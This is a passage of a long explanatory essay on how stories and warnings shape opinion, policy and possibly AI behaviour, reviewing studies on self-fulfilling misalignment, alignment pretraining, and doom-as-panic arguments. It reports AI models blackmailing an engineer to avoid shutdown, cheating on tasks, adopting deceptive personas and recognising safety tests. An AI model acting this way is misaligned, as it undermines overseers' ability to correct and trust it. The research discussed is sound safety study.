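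The differences remained after Leiserowitz allowed for age, politics and similar factors. But people of the same age and party can still differ in how much they care about the climate, and those who care more may be more likely to see the film. About 10 per cent of Americans saw it, so even if it caused the whole 11-point gap, it raised national concern by only about one point, too little for an ordinary opinion poll to detect. Leiserowitz, in *The Day After Tomorrow*, concludes that a film can have a social impact "at scale", which is fair if it means a couple of million people.

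In *Does tomorrow ever come?*, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) questioned the same people before and after they saw the film. They approached filmgoers in a cinema foyer in Norwich and got complete answers from 301 of them. Three-quarters had come because they liked the trailer, and only 5 per cent because they were interested in films about the environment.

Their average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a scale from 1 to 5. About a quarter became more concerned, an eighth became less concerned, and the rest gave the same answer as before. But they also thought it slightly less likely that they would experience climate change in their lifetimes. The average fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on a scale from 1 ("absolutely impossible") to 8 ("absolutely certain"). Some thought the film so far-fetched that it may have made the real danger seem far-fetched too.

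The viewers therefore became more worried about a danger but thought it less likely. A month later, eleven of the filmgoers met in small groups to discuss it. One had started recycling more, but several said everyday life had soon distracted them from the worry.

### Experiments with killer robots and *The Hunger Games*

Opponents of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, often call them "killer robots". Defenders of the weapons complain that this exploits people's memories of *The Terminator*. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested this complaint in a survey of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and described the results in Good Authority. They varied whether the survey used the phrase "killer robots". They also asked respondents which science fiction films and series they had seen. Half the sample got this question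 before the ones about the weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half got it afterwards.

Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. The difference between fans and other people is only a correlation, because people choose which films they watch. The reminder was assigned at random, but its effect appeared only in this small group.

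Carpenter and Young conclude that most Americans who fear these weapons have reasons of their own, and few respondents mentioned science fiction when asked to explain their view. However, the researchers tested the effect of reminding people of films, not the effect of the films. If decades of stories about robots had made the whole country more afraid, both halves of the sample would have shared that fear, and the researchers would still have found no difference between them.

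*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments with nearly a thousand participants. Some read a passage from *The Hunger Games*, a series about a rebellion against a cruel government, and then watched scenes from the film, while others did neither. Everyone then rated how justified various actions against an unjust government would be, from 0 for never to 100 for always. The table combines the three experiments. The last column uses unrounded figures.

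| Action against an unjust government | No story | *The Hunger Games* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 74 | 73 | −1 |
| Damaging property | 28 | 34 | +6 |
| Cyberattacks | 30 | 34 | +5 |
| Violent protest | 21 | 27 | +6 |
| Armed rebellion | 20 | 27 | +7 |

Jones and Paris showed another group scenes from *The Fast and the Furious*, which is violent but has no tyrant, to find out whether any violent film would do the same. These scenes had no significant effect. A third comparison used real news reports and footage of protests in Thailand in 2013 and 2014. Jones and Paris say in Good Authority that this material also had little effect, and that fiction can sometimes influence people more than news does.

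The evidence for that last claim is weaker than for the rest. In the experiment with the Thai news, people who saw *The Hunger Games* rated violent protest and armed rebellion only about 5 points higher than people who saw nothing, which could easily be due to chance. The gaps were larger, at 6 and 7 points, when they were compared with people who saw the news. Jones and Paris also used one-tailed tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction and so require weaker evidence. The combined result for armed rebellion is more reliable, with a plausible range of about 3 to 11 points.

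These ratings concern how people should respond to tyranny, not how likely it is. They also come from a single session, so the effect may have been gone by the next day. Jones and Paris found no support for the common belief that such stories make people lose trust in politics.

Stories about technology can also make it more familiar. In an experiment by Appel and others, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a leading role had a clearer, though not necessarily accurate, idea of such robots than people who watched a different film.

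### Writing yourself into the disaster

Most stories are about other people, but *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that helps people write about a disaster in their own lives. Participants first answer questions about their circumstances. A language model then writes an opening, such as an ordinary evening on which an attack on satellites stops card payments and phones from working. Participants continue the story for six or seven minutes, and the program suggests the next few words whenever they pause.

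The researchers tested it in two experiments, one with 1,007 people on cuts to science funding and one with 894 on attacks on satellites. They randomly assigned people to use the program to write about the subject, read someone else's story about it, or use the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Participants then said how relevant the danger felt to their own lives and what the government should do about it.

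The danger felt closer to people who had written about it than to those who had read a story. The difference was 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. A difference of 0.38 would put the average writer ahead of about 65 per cent of the readers, instead of 50 per cent. Compared with people who had written about something unrelated, the differences were 0.80 and 0.90.

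The effects on policy opinions were less consistent. Writing about satellites increased support for protecting them by 0.54 standard deviations compared with reading. For science funding, the increase was only 0.16, and the difference from unrelated writing was too small to be sure of. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about thirty times as much news coverage as satellite protection, a subject most people had probably never thought about.

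Some participants didn't believe their own stories. In the experiment on science funding, the program described a 14-month wait for a medical specialist, which helped some participants imagine the problem but struck others as absurd. One person called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". The program also suggested phoning an aunt who had died.

The researchers present the program as a partial substitute for experience, but it leaves out most of what experience teaches, such as the more than 18,000 days without a flood that someone sees by living below the dam for fifty years. Writing about the flood for seven minutes may help people who ignore a rare danger because nothing has happened yet, but it doesn't show them how rare the danger is. The same program could make an invented risk feel just as close, as Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge. They asked their questions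 straight after the writing, so the effect may also be short-lived.

### Articles and arguments about AI

Two studies from 2026 measured reactions to nonfiction warnings about AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what readers think of it, and found little or no immediate effect. To check that a single reading session could change anyone's mind at all, they also gave 97 people extracts from three articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. One extract compared AI with nuclear weapons.

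After reading the stories, people took a darker view of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times as probable if views had changed as if they had not. This ratio measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change. People also lost some confidence in safety testing, but the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and the later questions may have invited more doubtful answers. The results were inconclusive on whether readers' views about humans losing control of AI had changed. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed.

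Hou and colleagues compared these readers' later answers with their earlier ones, without a control group. But the session took 38 minutes on average, so outside events are unlikely to explain the changes. The articles probably changed some opinions, at least until the end of the survey.

The other study took place at a public talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarised the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the talk.

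The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad rose from about 51 to 57 per cent. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this exaggerates the change. People chose from ranges such as 40–60 and 60–80 per cent, so a few of them moving up one range could raise the median by 20 points. 61 per cent of people chose the same range both times.

Newcomers changed their minds the most. Of the fifteen who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, which is too few to show a pattern. Newcomers may have learned the most because the arguments were new to them, or they may have been the least able to spot weak ones. The survey results fit both explanations, and nobody can yet check whether anyone's estimate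 became more accurate.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk on extinction, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent. But only the Harvard respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so the 70 per cent is closer to a warning than a prediction.

### What Reagan saw at Camp David

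A story could matter a great deal by influencing one powerful person, even if it hardly changes public opinion. President Ronald Reagan watched films at Camp David most weekends, and two of them are said to have changed American policy.

In *WarGames*, released in June 1983, a teenager looking for new video games accidentally dials into a military computer, starts what he thinks is a game, and nearly causes a nuclear war. President Reagan saw the film the weekend it came out. A few days later, according to the journalist Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting about nuclear weapons and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. Vessey looked into it and told him a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security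 Decision Directive 145, which set a national policy for protecting government computers and gave the National Security Agency a leading role.

The dates fit, and the directive is public, but it does not mention *WarGames*. The account of the conversation depends largely on people's recollections. Experts had been giving the same warning for years. The computer scientist Willis Ware described the weaknesses of shared computers in 1967, and he later advised the film's screenwriters. In the summer of 1983, young hackers from Milwaukee broke into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. The film very likely led the president to ask about the problem sooner, but nobody can show that the directive depended on it.

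Reagan used this film sensibly. Like Leo Szilard after reading Wells, he took a possibility from a story and looked for better evidence, in his case by asking someone who could find out. The directive dealt with people breaking into computers, a risk for which there was good evidence, rather than a machine starting a war by itself.

In October 1983 Reagan watched the film *The Day After*, more than a month before the public did. He wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed", and that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war. Craig (2023) counts the film among the events of that autumn that led to "a stark reversal in Reagan’s rhetoric and policy". In January 1984 Reagan gave a much more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union.

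Reagan's diary is good evidence that *The Day After* upset him, but weak evidence that it changed his policy. He already believed in having a deterrent, and in March 1983 he had said he wanted to make nuclear weapons obsolete. That November, a NATO exercise alarmed Soviet commanders, and reports of their alarm later worried him too. The treaty that abolished medium-range missiles came only in 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in Moscow.

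Reagan was less careful with novels. British government papers show that in October 1986, after a summit with Gorbachev in Iceland, he recommended Tom Clancy's thriller *Red Storm Rising* to Margaret Thatcher as an excellent picture of Soviet intentions and strategy. This is a clear case of treating fiction as evidence. The political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave argue that Clancy's novels shaped important parts of American foreign policy in those years.

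### When scenarios replace probabilities

Governments also use invented stories deliberately. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, official investigators blamed a "failure of imagination", and American security agencies became more interested in scenarios that nobody would otherwise have considered. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a Brookings Institution paper, examines what happens when officials use such scenarios to predict the effects of AI and other new technologies.

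Traditionally, an analyst lists possible events, estimates the probability and harm of each, and decides where to spend money. Montgomery and Nelson accept that this can fail, because officials tend to round very small probabilities down to zero, and for many uses of AI nobody can calculate the probability. Planners may then stop estimating it and ask only how bad an event would be, which can be useful. In a 2001 exercise called Dark Winter, participants worked through an imaginary smallpox attack and found that hospitals had no room for a sudden wave of patients and that state and federal officials would clash. Those problems would matter in any large epidemic, however unlikely that attack was.

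A frightening scenario can hold so much attention that nobody asks how likely it is, and added detail can make a scenario seem more likely. If an agency commissions a story about a particular kind of attack, its staff may come to expect that kind of attack. Montgomery and Nelson cite an estimate that 90 per cent of the nuclear war scenarios at the RAND Corporation in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for it encouraged the government to keep missiles ready to launch at once, which made an accidental war more likely.

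They also criticise the "one per cent doctrine", under which the American government was to treat a 1 per cent chance of a serious threat as a certainty. They blame it for the fixation on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. By Nesse's rule, acting on a 1 per cent chance is sensible if the precaution does less than a hundredth as much harm as the danger would. That might justify more inspections, but an invasion is much harder to justify because a war is itself a disaster.

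Some of their advice about AI has held up less well. They call the story of a machine that destroys humanity to make paperclips "extraordinarily implausible" and worry that it distracts from more likely dangers, such as an AI that deliberately seizes power. But the story only illustrates a more general argument, that a machine could do great harm in pursuit of almost any goal. Rejecting that argument because of the paperclips is the same mistake as rejecting it because of *The Terminator*.

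Montgomery and Nelson also advise planners to keep their scenarios as close to the present world as possible, and to avoid any that depend on machine learning methods that don't yet exist. This rules out a lot of nonsense, but it works badly in a field that moves quickly. Kestin and Soares note that AI became capable of winning the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters predicted in 2021. A planner who followed the advice strictly might have left that possibility out.

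### Testing the future on people

In *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025), Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon propose turning stories into experiments in which researchers simulate a technology before it exists, randomly assign people to different versions of it, and record what they do. They quote the writer Frederik Pohl, who said that a good science fiction story should predict "not the automobile but the traffic jam". Forecasters have been worst at predicting technology's effects on society, so evidence about those effects would be especially valuable.

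Timing also matters, because a new technology is easiest to regulate when nobody knows what it will do, and by the time people know, it is often too late to change much. If psychologists had tested an imitation of social media in the 1990s, for example, they might have noticed that users compared themselves with others and felt worse.

Rahwan and colleagues have used the method themselves. Starting in 2016, they asked people what a driverless car should do if it could not avoid killing someone. People generally wanted such cars to save as many lives as possible, but preferred to buy one that would protect its passengers. A later version, the Moral Machine, collected more than 40 million decisions from around the world. In other experiments, people played games that reward cooperation with a partner. They cooperated less with a well-meaning machine than with a person, because they thought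 it acceptable to exploit a machine. These questions are no longer speculative, since millions of people now deal with AI agents.

The method's weakness is that people may not behave in a simulation as they would in the future. They are bad at predicting their own feelings even in familiar situations, and the real technology may turn out differently from the imitation. The researcher still has to choose which future to simulate. The Moral Machine drew worldwide attention to crashes in which a self-driving car can spare some people only by hitting others, though such crashes are very rare and ordinary software mistakes may matter far more.

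The experiments are most useful for learning how people would respond to a machine, including whether they would obey it or trust it too much. We can't use them to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. For example, a researcher can test whether people would hand control of a simulated dam to a computer, and what might persuade them to take it back, but finding out whether the computer would open the gates requires separate research.

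Other organisations have commissioned new stories. The French defence ministry hired a team of science fiction writers, who presented their first scenarios of future conflict in 2020. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, offered prizes for descriptions of a good world in 2045 in which machines had matched human intelligence for at least five years. Such projects may help people who can picture AI only as Skynet. A hopeful story is no better evidence than a frightening one, but it is more useful if it explains how people kept control of the machines, because engineers can then check whether the plan would work.

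## Can stories about hostile AI change how AI systems behave?

Companies train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on enormous amounts of text, including novels, film scripts and essays in which an AI turns on people. Some researchers suspect that models learn from this text how an AI behaves, and then behave that way. They call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*. An AI is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

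### From text to behaviour

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which the model predicts the next word in a huge collection of documents and a computer adjusts it after each guess. A model that does this well will continue a recipe as a recipe and a ghost story as a ghost story. If a robot in a story sees someone reach for its off switch, the model will tend to continue the story the way writers usually do.

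Developers then turn the model into an assistant. They train it on examples of good replies, reward the answers that people prefer, and have it practise tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the result. They also tell it that it is an AI. But this training can't cover every situation, and in an unfamiliar one the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave.

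A model can adopt a behaviour after reading a description of it, without seeing any examples. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a model trained on text stating that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When researchers told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

It is harder to show that models learn self-preservation specifically from stories about AI. In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked for the training passages that had most influenced a model's statement that it would rather not be shut down. One of the top two involved HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the other was about a man dying of thirst who meets a snake. Training on the many stories in which people try to stay alive could also lead a model to avoid being switched off.

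### A test with four kinds of training text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining* by changing the text used to train models. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and were far smaller than the leading commercial ones. They trained each model on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

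The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For a second, they removed about 9 per cent of that text, cutting documents that mentioned HAL 9000, Skynet or an AI company, or that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "kills". They trained two more on ordinary text with newly written documents added, at about 1 per cent of the total. One model's new documents showed an AI doing something harmful, and the other's showed an AI facing a similar choice and behaving well. The new documents included mock research papers, news reports and science fiction.

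The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a harmful and a harmless answer. In one, an AI is asked to design its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly pass on its own. The researchers based 2,671 questions on articles and podcasts about AI safety and wrote the new documents to match these questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

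The table shows how often models picked the harmful answer. The last column gives the result after two further rounds of training, one on example conversations and one on pairs of better and worse replies. The rows marked "at the end" are for extra models given the new documents only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after later training |
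|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 41% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Harmful AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Harmful AI added at the end | 74% | 68% | 48% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 12% |
| Well-behaved AI added at the end | 1% | 1% | 14% |

The documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate of harmful answers by 36 percentage points at first and by 29 after later training. Harmful documents spread through the whole of pretraining had a much smaller effect, raising the rate by 6 points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook ones. After later training, that model did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen plenty of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But harmful documents added at the end left a lasting increase of about 7 points.

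Two limitations make the result for ordinary web text less certain. Every question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option scores 50 per cent, the same as one that answers at random. The model trained with ordinary text had the strongest tendency to pick the first option, which may explain part of the gap between 45 and 31 per cent. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so they can't say how much the results would vary by chance.

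The experiment also does not isolate the effect of fiction, because the filter removed news and technical writing too. When Tice and colleagues added only fiction, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, it helped much less than documents written to match the questions. Most of a novel is about things other than AI, and a small model may not generalize from a kind robot in a story to a decision about its own successor.

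### Do the effects last in larger models?

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, OpenAI repeated part of the experiment on a model similar to o4-mini, which it had released in 2025. It trained one version on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, one on as many about harmful AI, and one on neither. It then trained all three on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

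On the original multiple-choice questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two versions trained on text about AI scored about the same, and at least as well as the version that was not. When the models carried out tasks on their own, the three average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on text about misbehaviour of either kind may make the subject more prominent, so that a model learns good behaviour faster. If so, even stories about treacherous AI might help a model learn to behave well.

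*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily later training overrides such documents. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns ships to trade routes, and gave a model of about 110 billion parameters 190 million tokens of text about AI dispatchers who follow a fair-trading charter. They then trained it on 8,192 decisions in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. When fairness and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples changed to favour profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13 per cent. In conversation, this model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

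This weakens the case for making AI safe mainly by training it on positive stories. It is also mildly reassuring about negative ones, since a little additional training afterward might override those too. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* describes a 2025 Anthropic study that fits this. Documents describing Claude as a habitual cheat made a model cheat more on a difficult task, but even simple later training largely removed the effect.

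### Why did Claude resort to blackmail?

The best-known case comes from a test that Anthropic published in 2025. An AI was given access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that it would soon be shut down and that the man responsible for the shutdown was having an affair. Claude 4 and models from other companies often threatened to expose him. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic's researchers said in May 2026 that they believed this behavior came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

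In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, so the model had little preparation for acting on its own. They think it treated the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. In a related test about sabotaging research, it behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the safety training applied mainly to the character called Claude. Training on invented stories about good AI, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

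But a remedy can work without addressing the original cause, as aspirin does for a headache. Kutasov and colleagues nearly eliminated the bad behaviour another way, by training Claude on conversations in which it advises people about their own ethical dilemmas. They never removed the hostile stories from pretraining to see whether the blackmail would stop.

There are at least two other explanations. One is that developers reward models for completing tasks, and a model that has learned to get past every obstacle may treat a person as one too. AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks such training matters much more than pretraining. It points out that Claude usually behaves like the polite assistant Anthropic trained it to be, and hardly ever like the Terminator. Geodesic Research, the group behind the experiments of Tice and colleagues, now also considers long training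 on difficult tasks a likely cause of misalignment in the most advanced models.

Kutasov and colleagues argue against this explanation because their models kept improving during reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards successful behaviour. However, they used tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so their result is little evidence of what happens when models are rewarded for finishing a job regardless of the consequences. When OpenAI rewarded its models for mathematics and programming, their scores improved on every conversation test except blackmail.

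The other explanation is that the test itself pushed models towards blackmail. It gave them a goal, a threat and a secret to use within a few emails. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's team as saying the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers. A scenario built to be dramatic may also be the kind most likely to make a model continue the drama, so the explanation about stories could be right too.

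When rewards teach a model to cheat, text also seems to influence what other behaviour the model picks up. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises another Anthropic study from 2025, in which models that had learned to cheat for rewards also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. Documents that broke the association between cheating and bad character prevented the unrelated misbehaviour.

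### How to tell the explanations apart

The most direct test would be to train two large models in the same way, except that one model's training text would contain nothing about hostile AI. If both blackmailed equally often, the stories would not be necessary for that behavior. Models trained only on old text might help, since The Decoder reports that researchers hope to use them to find out which traits depend on the training text. One such model, Talkie, was trained on no text from after 1930. That cutoff would still leave in *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.*, so the researchers would have to remove some books as well.

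Researchers could also keep the training text the same and vary the rewards. If a model blackmailed people more often the longer it practised difficult tasks, the rewards would be the more likely cause. To test the effect of the scenario, researchers could give the model an honest way to object, or tell it to play a human accountant who is about to lose his job. If it resorted to blackmail just as often when playing the accountant, stories about AI would be a poor explanation, though stories about desperate people might still be a good one.

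Text about AI can affect how a model behaves, at least in small models and on questions closely related to the text. Nobody has yet shown that science fiction caused serious misbehaviour in a commercial model. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who has done much to publicise the idea, told Transformer that it was still "pretty hypothetical". He noted that AI misbehaviour often looks suspiciously like what people had already described online. This could be because the writers were right, because researchers find only what they look for, or because the writing helped to cause the behaviour.

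### Remove the stories, add better ones, or leave them alone?

Developers could filter out text about hostile AI before training. Tice and colleagues found some benefit from this, but adding good examples worked much better. Once they had added those, filtering made little difference: after later training, 11 per cent of answers were harmful with filtering and 12 per cent without it. Keyword filters also miss influences that don't depend on particular words. *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) describes research in which models picked up violent tendencies from other models' text, even though that text never mentioned violence.

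Filtering also removes knowledge that a model may need. For example, an AI that has never encountered the idea of deception can't check another AI for it. The documents that worked best for Tice and colleagues often show an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it, so a model can learn about both the danger and good behaviour from the same document. Developers could also keep the hostile stories but label them as bad examples during training.

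The case for removing descriptions of safety tests and monitoring from training data is stronger. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, argues that without them a misbehaving model would have to work out how to avoid detection, and might make mistakes that expose it. Transformer reports that in some tests Claude Sonnet 4 recognised less than 10 per cent of the time that it was being tested, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, mentioned this more than 80 per cent of the time. Redwood thought Sonnet 4.5 had probably encountered similar tests in training.

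Others want to give models better stories about AI. In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, Finn (2026) complains that people have given models thousands of frightening ones. Better stories are easy to produce, because a model can write them. Kutasov and colleagues got better results from stories that explain why a character makes a good choice, but they don't know exactly which features matter. Good stories offer limited protection. When Tice and colleagues trained their models on bad medical advice, even the one previously trained on text about well-behaved AI began giving harmful answers on other subjects.

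### Can a warning about AI make the danger worse?

An article about treacherous AI might make an AI slightly more treacherous if a developer trains on it carelessly, whereas an article about cracks in a dam can't weaken the concrete. A warning about AI can therefore prompt people to prevent the harm while also adding to the text that may encourage it. *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, concludes that a positive world view has never been more beneficial to society.

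That is a weak reason to stop publishing warnings. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens on harmful AI, roughly 40,000 novels' worth, and when they spread these through pretraining, the increase was small and did not last. One more essay might persuade a reader while making almost no difference to a model. Developers also choose what to train on, and they would not know what to filter or counterbalance if nobody had described the danger.

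Detailed records of how a particular model behaved may need more careful handling than novels. While Anthropic was training Claude 4, the model sometimes took on the role of a deceptive AI from the company's published experiments, probably because it had read the transcripts. Anthropic had to do extra work to remove the behaviour. Researchers can still publish such transcripts if they mark the files clearly, so that developers can leave them out of the next model's training.

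## Are fears of AI catastrophe one more technology panic?

Many people dismiss warnings that AI will bring disaster. They argue that people have always predicted technological doom, that the predictions have always failed, and that this one looks like another of the same kind.

James Lewis, a technology policy analyst, argues in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, that the fear of AI is one more in a long line of panics, and that every earlier one turned out to be mistaken. He writes that the *New Republic* announced an age of famine in 1964, but an age of obesity followed. He adds that others thought in the early 1970s that the Earth could not sustain 4 billion people, and it now has 8 billion. The venture capitalist Sarah Guo told a conference in 2024 that people had at some point seen everything from trains to electricity as the end of the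 world. In *Palladium*, Landau-Taylor also lists AI as the latest popular doomsday, though he wants people to examine each prediction separately.

### Trains, electric light and black holes

Guo's examples don't support her claim. Some Victorian doctors suspected that the speed and jolting of trains could drive passengers mad, and newspapers reported attacks by "railway madmen". In 1889 New Yorkers saw a lineman die among the overhead wires, and many demanded that the lighting companies bury their cables. These people feared local harm, and those in New York had good reason to, but there is little sign that anyone expected trains or electric light to kill everybody.

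A better example is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. But physicists had studied the possibility and agreed there was no danger. AI researchers have reached no such agreement about AI, and some of the best-known warnings come from people who helped invent it.

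Many of the predictions on Lewis's list failed, but not all did. He accepts that nuclear weapons once posed a real existential risk, so by his own account at least one of the great technological fears was justified. He also mocks a commentator who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, because Covid-19 killed 7 million. That figure is the official count, and the World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021 alone. The commentator may have overestimated the size of the disaster, but he was right about the kind of harm, a year or less before it began.

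Lewis says that people who warn about AI are wrong, and that the question is why they do it. He suggests that Cold War films taught them to expect catastrophe, that failed wars and financial crises made them doubt their governments, and that frightening stories attract an audience. All of this may be true, but the same influences would lead people to warn about AI if it were dangerous.

### How many failures would be enough?

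Suppose every prediction of a technological apocalypse so far has failed. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how strongly this record counts against the next prediction. If something has not happened on any of n occasions, and we knew nothing beforehand about how often it happens, the chance that it will happen next time is 1/(n + 2).

Landau-Taylor lists four failed predictions of apocalypse before AI. Four failures imply a one in six (17 per cent) chance that the fifth will come true, which is more than three times the median estimate of the AI researchers who answered a survey in 2023. Twenty failures would imply 4.5 per cent, and it would take about a hundred to get below 1 per cent. Most people think the end of civilisation is less likely than one in six, and they are probably right, but they have to base this on what they know about weapons, harvests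 and computers, because a list of four failures is too short to show it.

A sceptic could count a hundred failed predictions of catastrophe by including the dates that preachers have set for the end of the world. But most of the predictions would then be religious prophecies, and it is unclear why their failure should tell us much about computer science. *Memetic Judo #1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a list by Will Petillo of only those warnings that many of the relevant experts supported: overpopulation, the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war. He thinks that the warning about overpopulation was false and that the other three dangers were real, but that people have so far averted or reduced them.

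Petillo admits that he wrote the list from memory, and his verdicts are generous. Nobody knows how much cooperation, rather than luck, helped us avoid nuclear war, and few climate scientists expect warming to kill everyone. But his choice of cases is no more arbitrary than the sceptics'. As with the dams on clay, the answer depends on which past cases we choose, and nobody has found a neutral way to choose them.

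One historical trend also points towards danger. The same post describes an idea from Connor Leahy, who runs an AI company and campaigns on AI risk. People can do more damage with gunpowder than with a sword, and more still with a nuclear arsenal, so if this "blast radius" keeps growing, one accident could eventually affect the whole Earth. Landau-Taylor accepts that technology's power to destroy has grown since 1918, but points out that this doesn't show whether to expect an apocalypse in five years or five hundred.

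### Coffee and halibut

One version of the argument is that because people once feared coffee would cause all sorts of trouble and it turned out to be safe, AI will be safe too. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander read this in a Twitter thread and wrote a long reply on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in 2024. He compared it to arguing that because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must be a fish.

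Alexander tried to find a better argument behind the coffee example. Perhaps it shows that a warning can be wrong, but hardly anyone denies this, and it does little to show that a particular warning is wrong, just as the existence of lottery winners doesn't make it reasonable to expect to win. Perhaps it is meant to remind readers of many other false alarms, such as the panic about violent video games. But readers can also remember tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin, which did enormous harm before most people took the danger seriously. To use the reminder fairly, a sceptic would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers. Mazur's count, about the closest anyone has come, does not show this.

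A third possibility is that coffee is a sample of the things people have worried about. If someone had picked it at random, its safety would be slight evidence that such worries are usually mistaken. But people who use the example looked for a fear that seems silly now, and anyone who looks for such a fear will find one.

Alexander noticed that people on his own side argue in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to point out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Alexander had enjoyed this story as a lesson in humility about what AI might do, but it is a single example, and experts have correctly called many other things impossible, such as perpetual motion machines.

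Arguments about bias have the same problem. Sceptics say that people tend to exaggerate dangers, while Eliezer Yudkowsky told Semafor that "humans have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist" (Albergotti, 2025, *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*). Both tendencies exist, so neither side can win the argument by citing only the one that supports it.

### How much is a warning worth?

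The sceptics do have a point that Alexander's halibut misses. If people raise the alarm about most new technologies, each alarm tells us less.

Imagine 2,000 new technologies, of which 100, or 5 per cent, are seriously dangerous. People warn about 95 per cent of the dangerous ones, which is 95 technologies, and 60 per cent of the 1,900 harmless ones, which is 1,140. That makes 1,235 warnings, of which 95 are true. A technology that people warn about therefore has a 95/1,235, or 7.7 per cent, chance of being dangerous, compared with 5 per cent for the whole group.

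A historian who studied all these warnings would find that 92 per cent of them were false. She would be wrong to infer that technologies people warn about are probably safer than the rest, because 8 per cent of them were dangerous, compared with only 5 of the 765 technologies that nobody warned about, or 0.7 per cent. The warning is weak evidence of danger, though the lack of one would have been fairly strong evidence of safety.

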